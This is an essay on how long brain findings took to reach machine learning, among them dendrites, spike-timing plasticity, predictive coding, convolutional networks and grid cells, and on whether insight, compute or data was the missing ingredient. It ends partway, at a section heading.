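*Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2024) found that networks with dendrite-like structure beat ordinary ones on several image tasks with far fewer parameters. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao, Poirazi and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of dendritic branches from that of sparse connections. It compares branched and ordinary networks with the same number of weights on ImageNet. For example, an ordinary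 layer with 8 inputs and 8 units has 8 × 8 = 64 weights. A layer with 4 inputs and 4 units also has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 if each unit has 4 branches, each with its own weights and nonlinear function. The branched networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, provided they had at least a quarter as many units.

The branches added little learning capacity, but they reduced the number of outputs that one layer has to send to the next. This could save a lot of energy, because fetching two numbers from a computer's memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

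The most ambitious recent test, *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (Safaai, Richards and colleagues, 2026), still uses AlexNet, a network from 2012. Safaai and colleagues replaced two of its last three layers with 4,096 branched excitatory neurons and 820 inhibitory ones. This version was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than one that used sparse ordinary layers with about the same number of final weights. But it was less accurate than the original AlexNet, and ordinary layers did about as well as the branched neurons when Safaai and colleagues pruned them to a similar size and retrained them. In separate tests on small photographs, longer chains of branches didn't improve accuracy on clean images.

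### Spike-timing-dependent plasticity

Hebb's theory implied that a synapse should be sensitive to which of its two cells fires first. William Levy and Oswald Steward reported evidence of this in 1983, and in 1997 Henry Markram and colleagues showed it in pairs of connected cortical neurons. *Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, a 2012 overview, notes that the theorist Wulfram Gerstner had independently predicted Markram's result. A common formula is

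Δw = A × e^(−t/τ) if the sending cell fires first, and −A × e^(−t/τ) if it fires second

Here t is the time between the two spikes, A is the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as t grows. If A is 0.01 and τ is 20 milliseconds, the synapse strengthens by about 0.006 when the sending cell fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell, but by only 0.0005 when it fires 60 milliseconds before.

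The spike-timing rule needs no error signal from the rest of the network, which makes it easy to build into a chip. But the synapse gets no information about whether the network's answer was right, so it learns whatever patterns recur, useful or not. Engineers have tried adding a reward signal that determines whether a change to the synapse takes effect. In *Multi-Depth Temporal Fusion for Feedforward, Locally Trained Spiking Neural Networks*, Attar, Cicciarella and Rossi (2026) trained four layers with the plain timing rule and a final classifier with the rewarded one. The early layers can discard information that the classifier needs, and no error signal corrects them, so Attar and colleagues added routes that carry early features straight to the end of the network. Their network beat earlier ones of its kind by 29.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy was only about 62.5%,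 more than 30 points below spiking networks trained by gradients.

The spike-timing-dependent plasticity rule works better when it is only one part of a model. *Attention via Synaptic Plasticity is All You Need* (2025) reports 94.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a spiking transformer whose attention mechanism is based on the rule.

### Feedback and predictive coding

In 1979 Kathleen Rockland and Deepak Pandya described connections that run from later visual areas of the monkey cortex back to earlier ones. According to Zador and colleagues, these feedback connections are at least as numerous as the forward ones. A standard image classifier has no feedback connections when it runs. The best-known theory of what these connections do in the brain is predictive coding, which Rao and Ballard used in a 1999 model. In this theory, later areas predict the activity of earlier ones, and the earlier areas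 send forward only the prediction errors.

Engineers have turned predictive coding into a substitute for backpropagation, usually with the predictions running forward. Suppose a weight of 1 connects an input of 1 to a middle unit, and another weight of 1 connects the middle unit to the output. The network predicts 1 at both units, but the correct output is 2. The standard method fixes the output at 2 and lets the middle unit settle at 1.5, where the sum of the squared errors is smallest. This leaves an error of 0.5 at each unit. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from multiplied by the error at the unit it leads to, so the change requires only local information.

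Depth has been the main difficulty with predictive coding. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) trained networks with more than 100 layers, but only on simple tasks. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) came close to backpropagation's performance with 15 hidden layers on a reduced version of ImageNet. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reported the first result on the full ImageNet. Its method nudges the output slightly toward the right answer, then slightly away from it, and compares the two states in which the network settles. With five guesses allowed per photograph, the ten-layer network had an error rate of 13.23%, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation.

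That is a small gap, but the method needs more computation. Kerjan and colleagues found that the network settles best in about as many rounds as it has layers, and their most accurate version has to settle twice for each correction. After training, the network runs forward like any other, so it uses feedback only to learn, while the brain appears to use feedback to see as well.

### Neuromodulators

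A neuromodulator is a chemical that changes how neurons respond or learn, often across a wide area. In 1976 Marcello Brunelli, Vincent Castellucci and Eric Kandel reported that serotonin strengthened certain synapses in the sea slug *Aplysia*. Zador and colleagues write that in mammals, noradrenaline signals novelty and shifts an animal between exploring and using what it knows, while acetylcholine helps to control when synapses can change. Reinforcement learning has long had an equivalent of dopamine's prediction error, but leading systems have no equivalent of the other neuromodulators.

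*Synchrony-Gated Plasticity with Dopamine Modulation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adds a dopamine-like signal to the training of spiking transformers. The signal controls an extra learning rule based on which units fire together. The method consistently improved results on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and two other datasets without slowing the finished network. But the method affects only the last part of the network and supplements the usual training rather than replacing it.

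Engineers already have ways other than neuromodulators to control how much a network learns. They train most large networks with Adam, a 2014 variant of gradient descent, or a close relative of it. Adam gives each weight its own step size, based on the recent history of its gradients. It doesn't fully replace neuromodulators, because it normally stops when training does and can't respond to something surprising a year later.

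### Excitatory and inhibitory cells

Most neurons either excite all the cells they contact or inhibit all of them. Neuroscientists call this Dale's principle, and *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) traces it to work by the physiologist Henry Dale in 1935. An artificial unit can excite one neighbor with a weight of 0.5 and inhibit another with a weight of −1. A network that followed Dale's principle would need two units for this.

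Earlier attempts to impose Dale's principle, under which each unit is either excitatory or inhibitory, usually made networks harder to train or less accurate. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) think one reason is that engineers fixed each unit's type at the start. In their network, units become excitatory or inhibitory during training, and the starting weights are smaller. It matched an ordinary recurrent network on 20 simple cognitive tasks, such as remembering a signal during a delay. It did better than the ordinary network at landing a simulated spacecraft and controlling a simulated running animal, and it forgot less when it learned four of the cognitive tasks one after another.

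These tests are very small by current standards. The method also departs from biology by letting units switch between exciting and inhibiting, which neurons in an adult brain rarely do. Wang and colleagues set out to copy this constraint, but they improved on earlier designs partly by relaxing it.

### Five explanations

There are at least five reasons why engineers might leave a finding unused, and more than one can apply.

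| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Current chips don't suit it | On a suitable chip, it saves energy or time at the same accuracy |
| It gives no advantage on the tasks | Networks of equal size do equally well without it |
| It is a constraint of biology, not a principle of intelligence | Brains do without it where the constraint is absent |
| Other methods already do its job | It helps basic networks but adds little to ones that have those methods |
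| Nobody understands it well enough | Neuroscientists disagree about its function, and a better theory leads to better results |

Wu's comparison at equal size is good evidence against dendrites having a general advantage in accuracy. The pruned layers in Safaai's experiment suggest that ordinary sparse connections can serve much of the same function. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) raises the possibility that neurons need separate compartments to learn well from local information alone. If so, experiments that train branched networks with backpropagation will miss the main benefit, because backpropagation already delivers an error signal to every weight. A fairer test would compare branched and unbranched networks that both have to learn locally.

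Dendrites may also help with tasks that standard tests leave out. *Avoiding Catastrophe*, a 2022 study, found that a network with active dendrites far outperformed an ordinary one with 500,000 more weights when both learned many tasks at once. The dendrites use information about the current task to determine which units respond. Many large language models have a mixture of experts, which sends each word through only a few of the model's many subnetworks and may have a similar effect. Adding dendrites to such a model would show whether they still help.

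The energy argument for dendrites is more promising, though it rests mainly on estimates of how far signals have to travel. The biological constraint behind it can also be useful to engineers. Brains have limited room for long fibers and limited energy for sending signals along them, and computer chips have a similar problem with moving data.

Spikes look more like a response to a constraint that engineers don't share. A smoothly varying voltage fades as it travels down a long fiber, but a spike returns to full size along the way, as Adrian showed with his drugged nerves. Many cells in the retina send signals over less than a millimeter, and they mostly use graded voltages instead, as one would expect if the main purpose of spikes is to cover distance. Digital chips don't need spikes to send an exact number across a room.

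*Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) describes a small network that has dendritic branches and spikes and learns from examples in its input. Replacing the spikes with graded signals raised its accuracy by 3 percentage points, so its ability to learn this way came from the branches, and the spikes lowered its accuracy.

Spikes could still be worth using to save energy, and the simulated circuit for SpikingBrain2.0 is some evidence that they are. The best test would run equally accurate models on a neuromorphic chip and a current graphics chip, and measure the energy each whole system uses, including its memory. If the neuromorphic system used far less energy, hardware would better explain why engineers haven't adopted spikes. Otherwise, there would be little reason to expect engineers to adopt them.

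Lack of understanding better explains why machine learning has not taken up spike-timing-dependent plasticity. The neuroscientists John Lisman and Nelson Spruston have argued that its biological relevance is overrated, and the 2012 overview calls this an important criticism. If spike timing is only one of several things that change a synapse, engineers who use the timing rule alone have been testing only part of the brain's method. The rule's poor results would then be weak evidence of how well the complete method would work.

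### The 2025 workshop's three gaps

Zador and colleagues think that neglected principles from neuroscience could fix the main weaknesses of current AI. Their paper came out of a National Science Foundation workshop that brought together about seventy researchers and program managers in August 2025. Zador and colleagues identify three gaps: AI can't interact with the physical world, it stops learning once training ends and is brittle as a result, and it wastes energy and data. They believe these gaps are architectural and that scaling alone is unlikely to close them.

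For the first gap, they recommend designing a robot's body and controller together and training it to predict the results of its own actions. For the second, they recommend several memory systems that learn at different speeds, neuromodulators to control them, and fast reflexes underneath slower planning. For the third, they recommend sparse activity, spikes, feedback, and chips that store and process information in the same place. Their goals for the next five years include adding neuromodulators and dendritic computation to existing types of network. Within twenty years, they hope for a computer that matches today's large AI clusters while using less than a kilowatt of power.

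The first gap was already narrower than they describe when they say that AI "cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes". In April 2025, four months before the workshop, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot putting dishes in the sink and tidying bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The robot made mistakes, and robots are still much less dependable at housework than language models are at programming. The robot's controller was a transformer trained on data from robots and the web, so this progress came from scaling up the usual methods. Driverless taxis, which also rely on conventional deep learning, were carrying paying passengers in several American cities by then.

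The second gap is real, but the paper overstates it. Leading language models normally keep the same weights while people use them. Long inputs, saved notes and searches compensate for this, though Zador and colleagues call them workarounds. By late 2026, AI agents using these workarounds can finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some companies also retrain models on recent use. In 2025, for example, the makers of the coding tool Cursor began updating its autocomplete model throughout the day based on which suggestions programmers accepted.

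Zador and colleagues also say that a language model has "no internal signal that anything is wrong" when it makes things up. But researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct, so there is some signal, even if models don't use it reliably. There is still no model that learns steadily from its own experience for years without losing older skills. The experiments with dendrites and with separate excitatory and inhibitory units both reduced interference between tasks, but nobody has yet shown the same benefit in a leading language model.

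The paper compares the energy used to train a leading language model, about 50 gigawatt-hours, with the brain's 20 watts. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, so the training run uses as much energy as roughly 14,000 brains do in those years. But people can share a trained model. Divided among 100 million users, the training energy is half a kilowatt-hour each, which a brain uses in about a day. Running the model takes more energy. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds, though an agent that works for hours uses far more.

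The paper's description of the cause is also out of date. It says that transformers use billions of parameters at every step "regardless of input", but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters at each step, selected according to the input. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers have found a form of sparse activity that suits ordinary graphics chips and needs no spikes.

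The gap in data is the hardest to dispute. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. SpikingBrain2.0 doesn't narrow this gap. Its builders used only 14 billion tokens in the main stages of the conversion, but they started with a Qwen3 model already trained on the 36 trillion.

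## Missing insight or missing compute and data

Fifty years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper and AlexNet. For part of that time nobody had the right idea, and for the rest people had the idea but lacked the computing power ("compute") or training data to get much out of it. Forecasters need to tell these two causes of delay apart because computers have improved fairly steadily and ideas haven't. They can do this by asking whether the next step would have worked on the machines and data of the day. If so, the field lacked an insight, or the people who could have used an existing one hadn't heard of it. If not, an earlier insight would have made little difference.

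### Three stretches of the convolutional lag

| Stretch | Years | What was missing | Could the day's machines have run the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding to first model, 1962–1980 | 18 | A complete design | Yes, slowly |
| First model to a network trained by backpropagation, 1980–1989 | 9 | A training method that network researchers knew about | Yes |
| First working use to general use, 1989–2012 | 23 | Compute and labeled photographs | No |

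The answers in the last column come from rough arithmetic. The neocognitron needed a little over a million multiplications to process one image. IBM's 7090, a large computer released in 1959, could multiply two numbers and add the result to a total in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. At that speed, Fukushima's 100 training presentations would have taken a few hours. The network's roughly 40,000 weights and outputs would just about have fit in its memory with two packed into each word. Computer time was expensive, and Fukushima needed many attempts to find good settings, but hardware doesn't explain an 18-year wait. Hubel and Wiesel had sketched a hierarchy of cells without saying how its connections would form, and Fukushima worked on simpler networks for about a decade before he had a design that learned.

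Training LeCun's zip code network took roughly 64 billion additions and multiplications. The 7090 would have needed between a week and a month. In 1970, the year of Linnainmaa's thesis on backpropagation, the fastest computer was the CDC 7600, which could have finished in about two hours. Liu's doubt that anyone could have done much with backpropagation on 1970s computers therefore looks too pessimistic, at least for a task this small. Most people who needed the method didn't hear of it until 1986.

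AlexNet, by contrast, took about seven million times as many operations to train as the zip code network. LeCun's workstation, at the speed it achieved in 1989, would have needed about 60,000 years. A Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time, would have needed between five and six years at its theoretical top speed. Nobody then had 1.2 million labeled photographs to train it on, either. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* names two things AlexNet couldn't have done without: the ImageNet collection, released in 2009, and CUDA, software that Nvidia announced in 2006 to let its graphics chips do other kinds of calculation.

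Even in this last stretch, better ideas could have replaced some of the compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated in 2020 that improved methods had cut the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. With 2019 methods, the Cray might have reached that accuracy in about seven weeks, though it would still have needed the photographs.

### Karpathy's reconstruction

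In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the zip code network to see how much 33 years of progress would improve it. The original took three days to train on a Sun workstation, while his version took about 90 seconds on a fanless laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. The postal digits seem to be lost, so he shrank images from MNIST, a later collection of handwritten digits, to the same size and used the same number of them. He had to guess some details that the 1989 paper leaves out.

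He then added modern methods one at a time. He started with a measure of error designed for choosing among categories, then added the Adam optimizer. Next he shifted the training images by up to a pixel, so that the network trained on slightly different copies. Finally he added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them, and replaced tanh with ReLUs.

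| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 102 | 5.00% |
| Rebuilt network | 82 | 4.09% |
| With the new error measure | 87 | 4.38% |
| Adding Adam | 72 | 3.59% |
| Adding shifted images | 43 | 2.19% |
| Adding dropout and ReLUs | 32 | 1.59% |
| Rebuilt network with 50,000 training images | 54 | 2.74% |
| All the new methods and 50,000 images | 24 | 1.25% |

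Modern methods removed about 60% of the rebuilt network's mistakes, while seven times as much data, with no new methods, removed about a third. These results only partly favor insight over data, because the largest single improvement came from shifting the images, which is a simple way to make more data. The new methods also needed more passes through the data and would have stretched the original three days of training to nearly twelve.

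After trying a few more tricks without much success, Karpathy concluded that further large gains would have to come from a larger network, and that in 1989 he would soon have been stuck without a bigger computer. He didn't test a larger network, so his experiment can't show how much it would have helped. Digits are also an easy test, and a network that is already right 96% of the time has little room to improve with more compute.

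### An old method on a graphics card

*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) tested size more directly. It used standard backpropagation, an S-shaped activation function and ordinary layers in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, without convolution, rectifiers or pretraining. The best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and it misread 35 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits (0.35%). The previous record was 0.39%, set by a convolutional network with pretraining.

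The graphics card ran the network about 40 times faster than the computer's main processor. Training the best network took just under five days, so without the card it would have taken roughly six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that better hardware might matter more than better algorithms.

Their program also rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 training images before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The warping method came from a 2003 paper by other researchers. Cireşan and colleagues credited the warping with allowing such a large network to work on new digits, and they didn't report a version without it. Their record therefore shows what an old learning rule can do with both compute and a nearly endless supply of altered examples.

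For a while, then, brute-force computation had an advantage without using the layout that engineers took from the visual cortex. But by 2012 the same laboratory was running convolutional networks, which use that layout, on graphics cards and had cut the error rate to 0.23%.

### Sutton's lesson and Hooker's lottery

Sutton thinks this pattern runs through the whole history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. He says this helps at first but then stops helping, and a general method that can use far more compute eventually overtakes these programs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks search and learning are the two kinds of method that can keep using more compute.

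If Sutton is right, a finding about the brain is useful only if it improves a general method, and engineers with bigger computers will outperform those who copy particular circuits. But he acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", and convolution is the best-documented example of machine learning borrowing from neuroscience. He also warns mainly against "building in how we think we think", a mistake more likely to come from introspection than from recording neurons.

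Sutton's argument is about which methods perform best once compute is plentiful, and it doesn't address how long people will take to invent them. Sutton himself took years to work out temporal-difference learning.

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that the kind of hardware matters as well as the amount. An idea can win out over a better one because it suits the available computers and software. Her main example is what she calls the "lost decades" of neural networks. Ordinary processors handle instructions largely one after another and spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which chips can do much faster in parallel. Several groups built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of these suited logic programs better than neural networks, and there were too few customers to fund new versions.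 The solution was graphics chips, for which video games had created a mass market. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. Hooker reports that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

She makes a similar argument about software. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favored the languages Lisp and Prolog, which suited programs that reason by rules but were awkward for neural networks. LeCun's group got around this by writing its own neural network simulator in Lisp.

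The hardware lottery explains the third stretch of the convolutional lag better than the first two. The 1989 network was small enough to train more slowly on a modern graphics chip than on Karpathy's laptop processor, so parallel hardware would have helped it little. Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The known cases are mostly ideas that eventually succeeded, such as neural networks, and nobody can list the good ideas that never got a suitable machine. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about chips designed for transformers, which could hold back rivals such as text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

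### Six breakthroughs and their datasets

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, thinks the missing input was usually data. His 2016 Edge essay, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, compares the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six well-known advances.

| Advance | Age of algorithm, in years | Age of dataset, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
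| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies photographs, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari agent, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggests that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often sit unused in the literature until a good dataset becomes available. He offers this as a hypothesis, and his choice of cases can't establish it. He picked the "most publicized" advances of the previous thirty years, which leaves out large datasets that weren't followed by a breakthrough. His list therefore can't show how often a new dataset is followed by one.

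He also dates the two columns differently. For the algorithm, he counts from the earliest version of the main idea, even though every system used something newer. He counts 25 years for GoogLeNet's algorithm because convolutional networks trained by backpropagation date from 1989, but GoogLeNet also used dropout, which was two years old. For the dataset, he counts from the version the team used. The Google team gathered its text in the year of the breakthrough, probably because it already had a method that could use the text. If so, the short gap doesn't show that the breakthrough had been waiting for the dataset.

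A third column for hardware would probably resemble the one for data. Deep Blue ran on hundreds of custom chess chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. Wissner-Gross attributes its victory to a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, whereas Sutton attributes it to massive search on special hardware. Sutton's explanation is more convincing here, because the games mainly helped with the opening moves. The Atari "dataset" was a set of emulated games from the 1970s and 1980s. The agent made its own training data by playing them, and it also needed a graphics chip.

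The ImageNet case is stronger, since no earlier collection of labeled photographs was close to its size. A fairer test of the general claim would be to list large datasets as they came out and count how many led to a breakthrough within three years.

### Algorithms that need scale

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the progress in language models comes from better algorithms, usually by estimating how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one's performance. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which seems to suggest many new ideas.

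In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the ideas behind this progress by removing improvements from small transformers and measuring how much efficiency fell. Most of the changes they tested saved less than half the compute. Those changes and the switch to the transformer together gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain at the smallest scale. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested raised the total to about 76-fold.

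They explain most of the remaining gap by scale. They compared transformers to LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated an advantage of 352-fold at 2023 training budgets. Model builders gained another factor of 3.7 by correcting the balance between model size and training data, a correction that also matters more for larger models. All other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to roughly 3,400, and the first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

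Much of what looked like a stream of insights may therefore have been two insights and a great deal of compute. But the evidence leaves a large range of scales untested. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a similar split in their own small models. Improvements they classed as independent of compute, such as better ways to encode word order, gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. Those they classed as dependent on compute made the smallest models worse and caught up with the standard design only as the models grew.

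These results make it harder to test whether an idea would have worked on the computers of its time, because some ideas would have worked, but not well enough for anyone to notice. A researcher who had invented something like the transformer in 1995 might have tried it on a tiny network, seen no benefit and moved on. If the idea had come from neuroscience, the researcher would probably have blamed the biology rather than the size of the network.

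Better data also accounts for some of the progress credited to algorithms. Millidge argued this from experience, without detailed evidence, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Patel and Han then tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training small models with every combination of designs and datasets published from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. They caution that new designs were probably most valuable for making very large training runs possible, which small models can't show. Small models may also benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen data, since they have less capacity for anything else.

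Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) breaks down one example of falling training costs. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000, and by early 2026 Karpathy could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes, who stresses that he is not an expert on training language models, guesses that this 600-fold saving consists of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware and 8 from better data. On his numbers, better learning algorithms reduced the cost by a smaller factor than either cheaper hardware or better data.

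### Cheap ideas that came late

More compute or data doesn't solve every problem. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that an ordinary network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on the images it had trained on. A shortage of data would have hurt it only on new images. They fixed the problem with residual connections, which add each block's input to its output and require almost no extra computation. A group in Switzerland had published a related method a few months earlier. Without these inventions, engineers with faster chips would have struggled to use much deeper networks.

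Researchers had enough compute to test other useful ideas long before anyone proposed them. Dropout dates from 2012, but the original workstation could have run Karpathy's version of the 1989 network with it. Dropout gave him 11 fewer mistakes out of 2,007, a small gain that could be partly luck. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed that networks with several layers learn much better if the random starting weights are the right size for each layer, a change that takes no extra compute.

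AlexNet's builders later said that the deep networks of the 1980s had lacked labeled data and compute, and that researchers had been wrong to blame the training method. This explanation is mostly convincing, and Cireşan's deep network, which used none of the newer techniques, supports it. Rectification also looks more like a way to save training time than a necessity. Without the sixfold speed-up that the Toronto team measured for ReLUs, AlexNet would have taken about a month to train.

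An easy test can also make a useful idea look unimportant. Fukushima had used rectifiers in 1969, so anyone could have tried them in the zip code network. Karpathy later did, and found that the swap alone made little difference. Residual connections and normalization also matter mainly in networks much larger than anyone could train in 1989, so engineers had little reason to look for them until they ran into the problems these methods solve.

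Compute also affects how quickly people have ideas, because most new ideas in machine learning fail and researchers often find the good ones by trying many variations. At three days per run, a researcher with one workstation could train the zip code network about 120 times in a year. Karpathy's laptop could do 120 runs in three hours. Faster computers therefore help researchers both find and use insights sooner. They don't help much with the step that took Fukushima so long, which was turning a description of cells in a cat's brain into something a computer could run.

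## Whether the lag has been shrinking

Findings about the brain might be expected to reach machine learning sooner now that computers are vastly faster than in the 1960s and some AI companies have hired neuroscientists. Two cases from DeepMind seem to show this. Its researchers published a method in 2017 that people link to a finding from 2009, and another in 2018 that people link to a finding from 2005. The lags to a first working use were therefore 8 and 13 years, compared with 27 years for convolutional networks.

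### Lasting synapses and grid cells

The 2017 method, elastic weight consolidation, reduces catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. In 2009 Guang Yang and colleagues trained mice on a movement task and watched their dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where most excitatory synapses sit. A small share of the spines that grew during training lasted for months, even if the mice later learned something else. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues used light to shrink the spines that training had enlarged, and the mice lost the skill. The brain seemed to protect a skill by keeping certain synapses stable.

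James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind did something similar with weights. Once a network has learned task A, their method estimates how much its performance on A depends on each weight. While the network learns task B, it minimizes

loss on B + k × Σ F × (w − w_A)²

Here w_A is a weight's value after task A, F is its importance to A, and k sets how strongly the network's earlier learning is protected. Suppose two weights are both 1 after task A, and the loss on task B is (w − 3)² for each, which is lowest when w is 3. If k is 1, each weight settles at (3 + F) / (1 + F). A weight with an importance of 9 moves only to 1.2, while one with an importance of 0.25 moves to 2.6.

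Kirkpatrick and colleagues cited both mouse studies, so the lag could be eight years or two, depending on which study is counted. Their formula came from Bayesian statistics and uses what was learned from task A as the starting belief about the weights for task B. Stefano Fusi and colleagues had published a theory in 2005, before either mouse study, in which synapses become harder to change as a memory stabilizes. An idea probably did pass from neuroscience to machine learning here, but the mouse studies seem to have encouraged the work more than they shaped the method.

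Elastic weight consolidation let one network learn several Atari games in a row, though it scored lower than separate networks trained on each game would have. In a harder test, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias taught a network the ten digits two at a time, then tested whether it could tell all ten apart. With elastic weight consolidation, the network got about 20% right, the score it would get by recognizing only the last pair. Methods that replayed examples of the earlier digits got more than 90% right. Companies that continue training a language model usually mix in some of the older data, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones.

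The 2018 method concerned navigation. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group in Norway reported cells in the rat entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that fire when the rat is at regularly spaced points, arranged like the corners of triangular tiles covering the floor. Theorists published simulations of these grid cells within about a year. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to track a simulated rat's position from its speed and turns, and about a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns. An agent that included this network navigated virtual mazes better than an expert human player and took shortcuts when they opened up.

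The 13-year lag is hard to interpret because Banino's group didn't build grid cells into the network. Grid patterns emerged when the group trained it to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal which way the rat is facing. If the lag starts from the biology that went into the design, it is 47 years, since O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported place cells in 1971. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks of this kind and found that grid patterns appeared only with particular ways of encoding the place signal. This makes Banino's experiment weaker evidence that any good navigator will develop grid cells.

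Neither method reached general use. Driverless cars and most mobile robots locate themselves using methods that engineers developed from geometry and probability theory.

### Sixteen cases in one table

A dash means that the event hasn't happened yet or that the evidence is too unclear to date it. For replay and dopamine, "general use" means general use within reinforcement learning.

| Idea | Finding | First model | First working use | General use | Label | Measures a lag? |
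|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-none firing | 1914 | 1943 | – | – | Transfer | To first model |
| Changing synapses | 1973 | 1956 | – | – | Transfer from a 1949 theory | No |
| Hierarchy in the visual cortex | 1962 | 1980 | 1989 | 2012 | Transfer | Yes |
| Rectification | 1926 or 1978 | 1969 | 2009 | 2012 | Transfer, then reinvention | No |
| Divisive normalization | Early 1980s | 1992 | 2008 | 2012, dropped by about 2015 | Transfer | Yes |
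| Replay | 1989 | 1991 | 2013 | 2015 | Convergence | No |
| Dopamine and prediction error | Early 1990s | 1988 | Early 1990s | 2015 | Reverse flow | No |
| Dopamine and distributions | 2020 | 2017 | 2017 | – | Reverse flow | No |
| Grid cells | 2005 | 2006 | 2018 | – | Transfer, loosely | To the first two dates |
| Lasting synapses | 2009 | 2005 | 2017 | – | Transfer, probably | To first working use |
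| Spikes | 1926 | – | – | – | Not adopted | Minimum only |
| Excitatory and inhibitory cells | 1935 | – | – | – | Not adopted | Minimum only |
| Neuromodulators | 1976 | – | – | – | Not adopted | Minimum only |
| Feedback connections | 1979 | – | – | – | Not adopted | Minimum only |
| Spike timing | 1983 | – | – | – | Not adopted | Minimum only |
| Dendritic spikes | 2000 | – | – | – | Not adopted | Minimum only |

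Backpropagation is missing because there is no brain finding from which to measure its lag. Engineers have used each of the six unadopted findings in models and experimental systems, but which system counts as the first depends on how much of the biology it has to include. By 2026, dendritic spikes had gone 26 years without coming into general use, and spikes of any kind had gone 100 years, so if either ever does, its lag will be at least that long.

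Only four rows include a lag from a finding to its first working use. These lags are 27, about 26, 13 and 8 years, from the earliest finding to the latest. The lags to a first model also fall, from 29 years for all-or-none firing to 18 for the visual hierarchy, about 10 for normalization and 1 for grid cells.

The fall in lags to a first model is probably real. There were no programmable computers in 1914, and few physiologists had access to one in 1962. By 2005, neuroscience had many theorists who had their own computers and were looking for findings to simulate. But a simulation that explains a recording may not help an engineer, so this part of the delay can shrink to almost nothing without leading to better AI systems.

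### Findings that haven't had time to be slow

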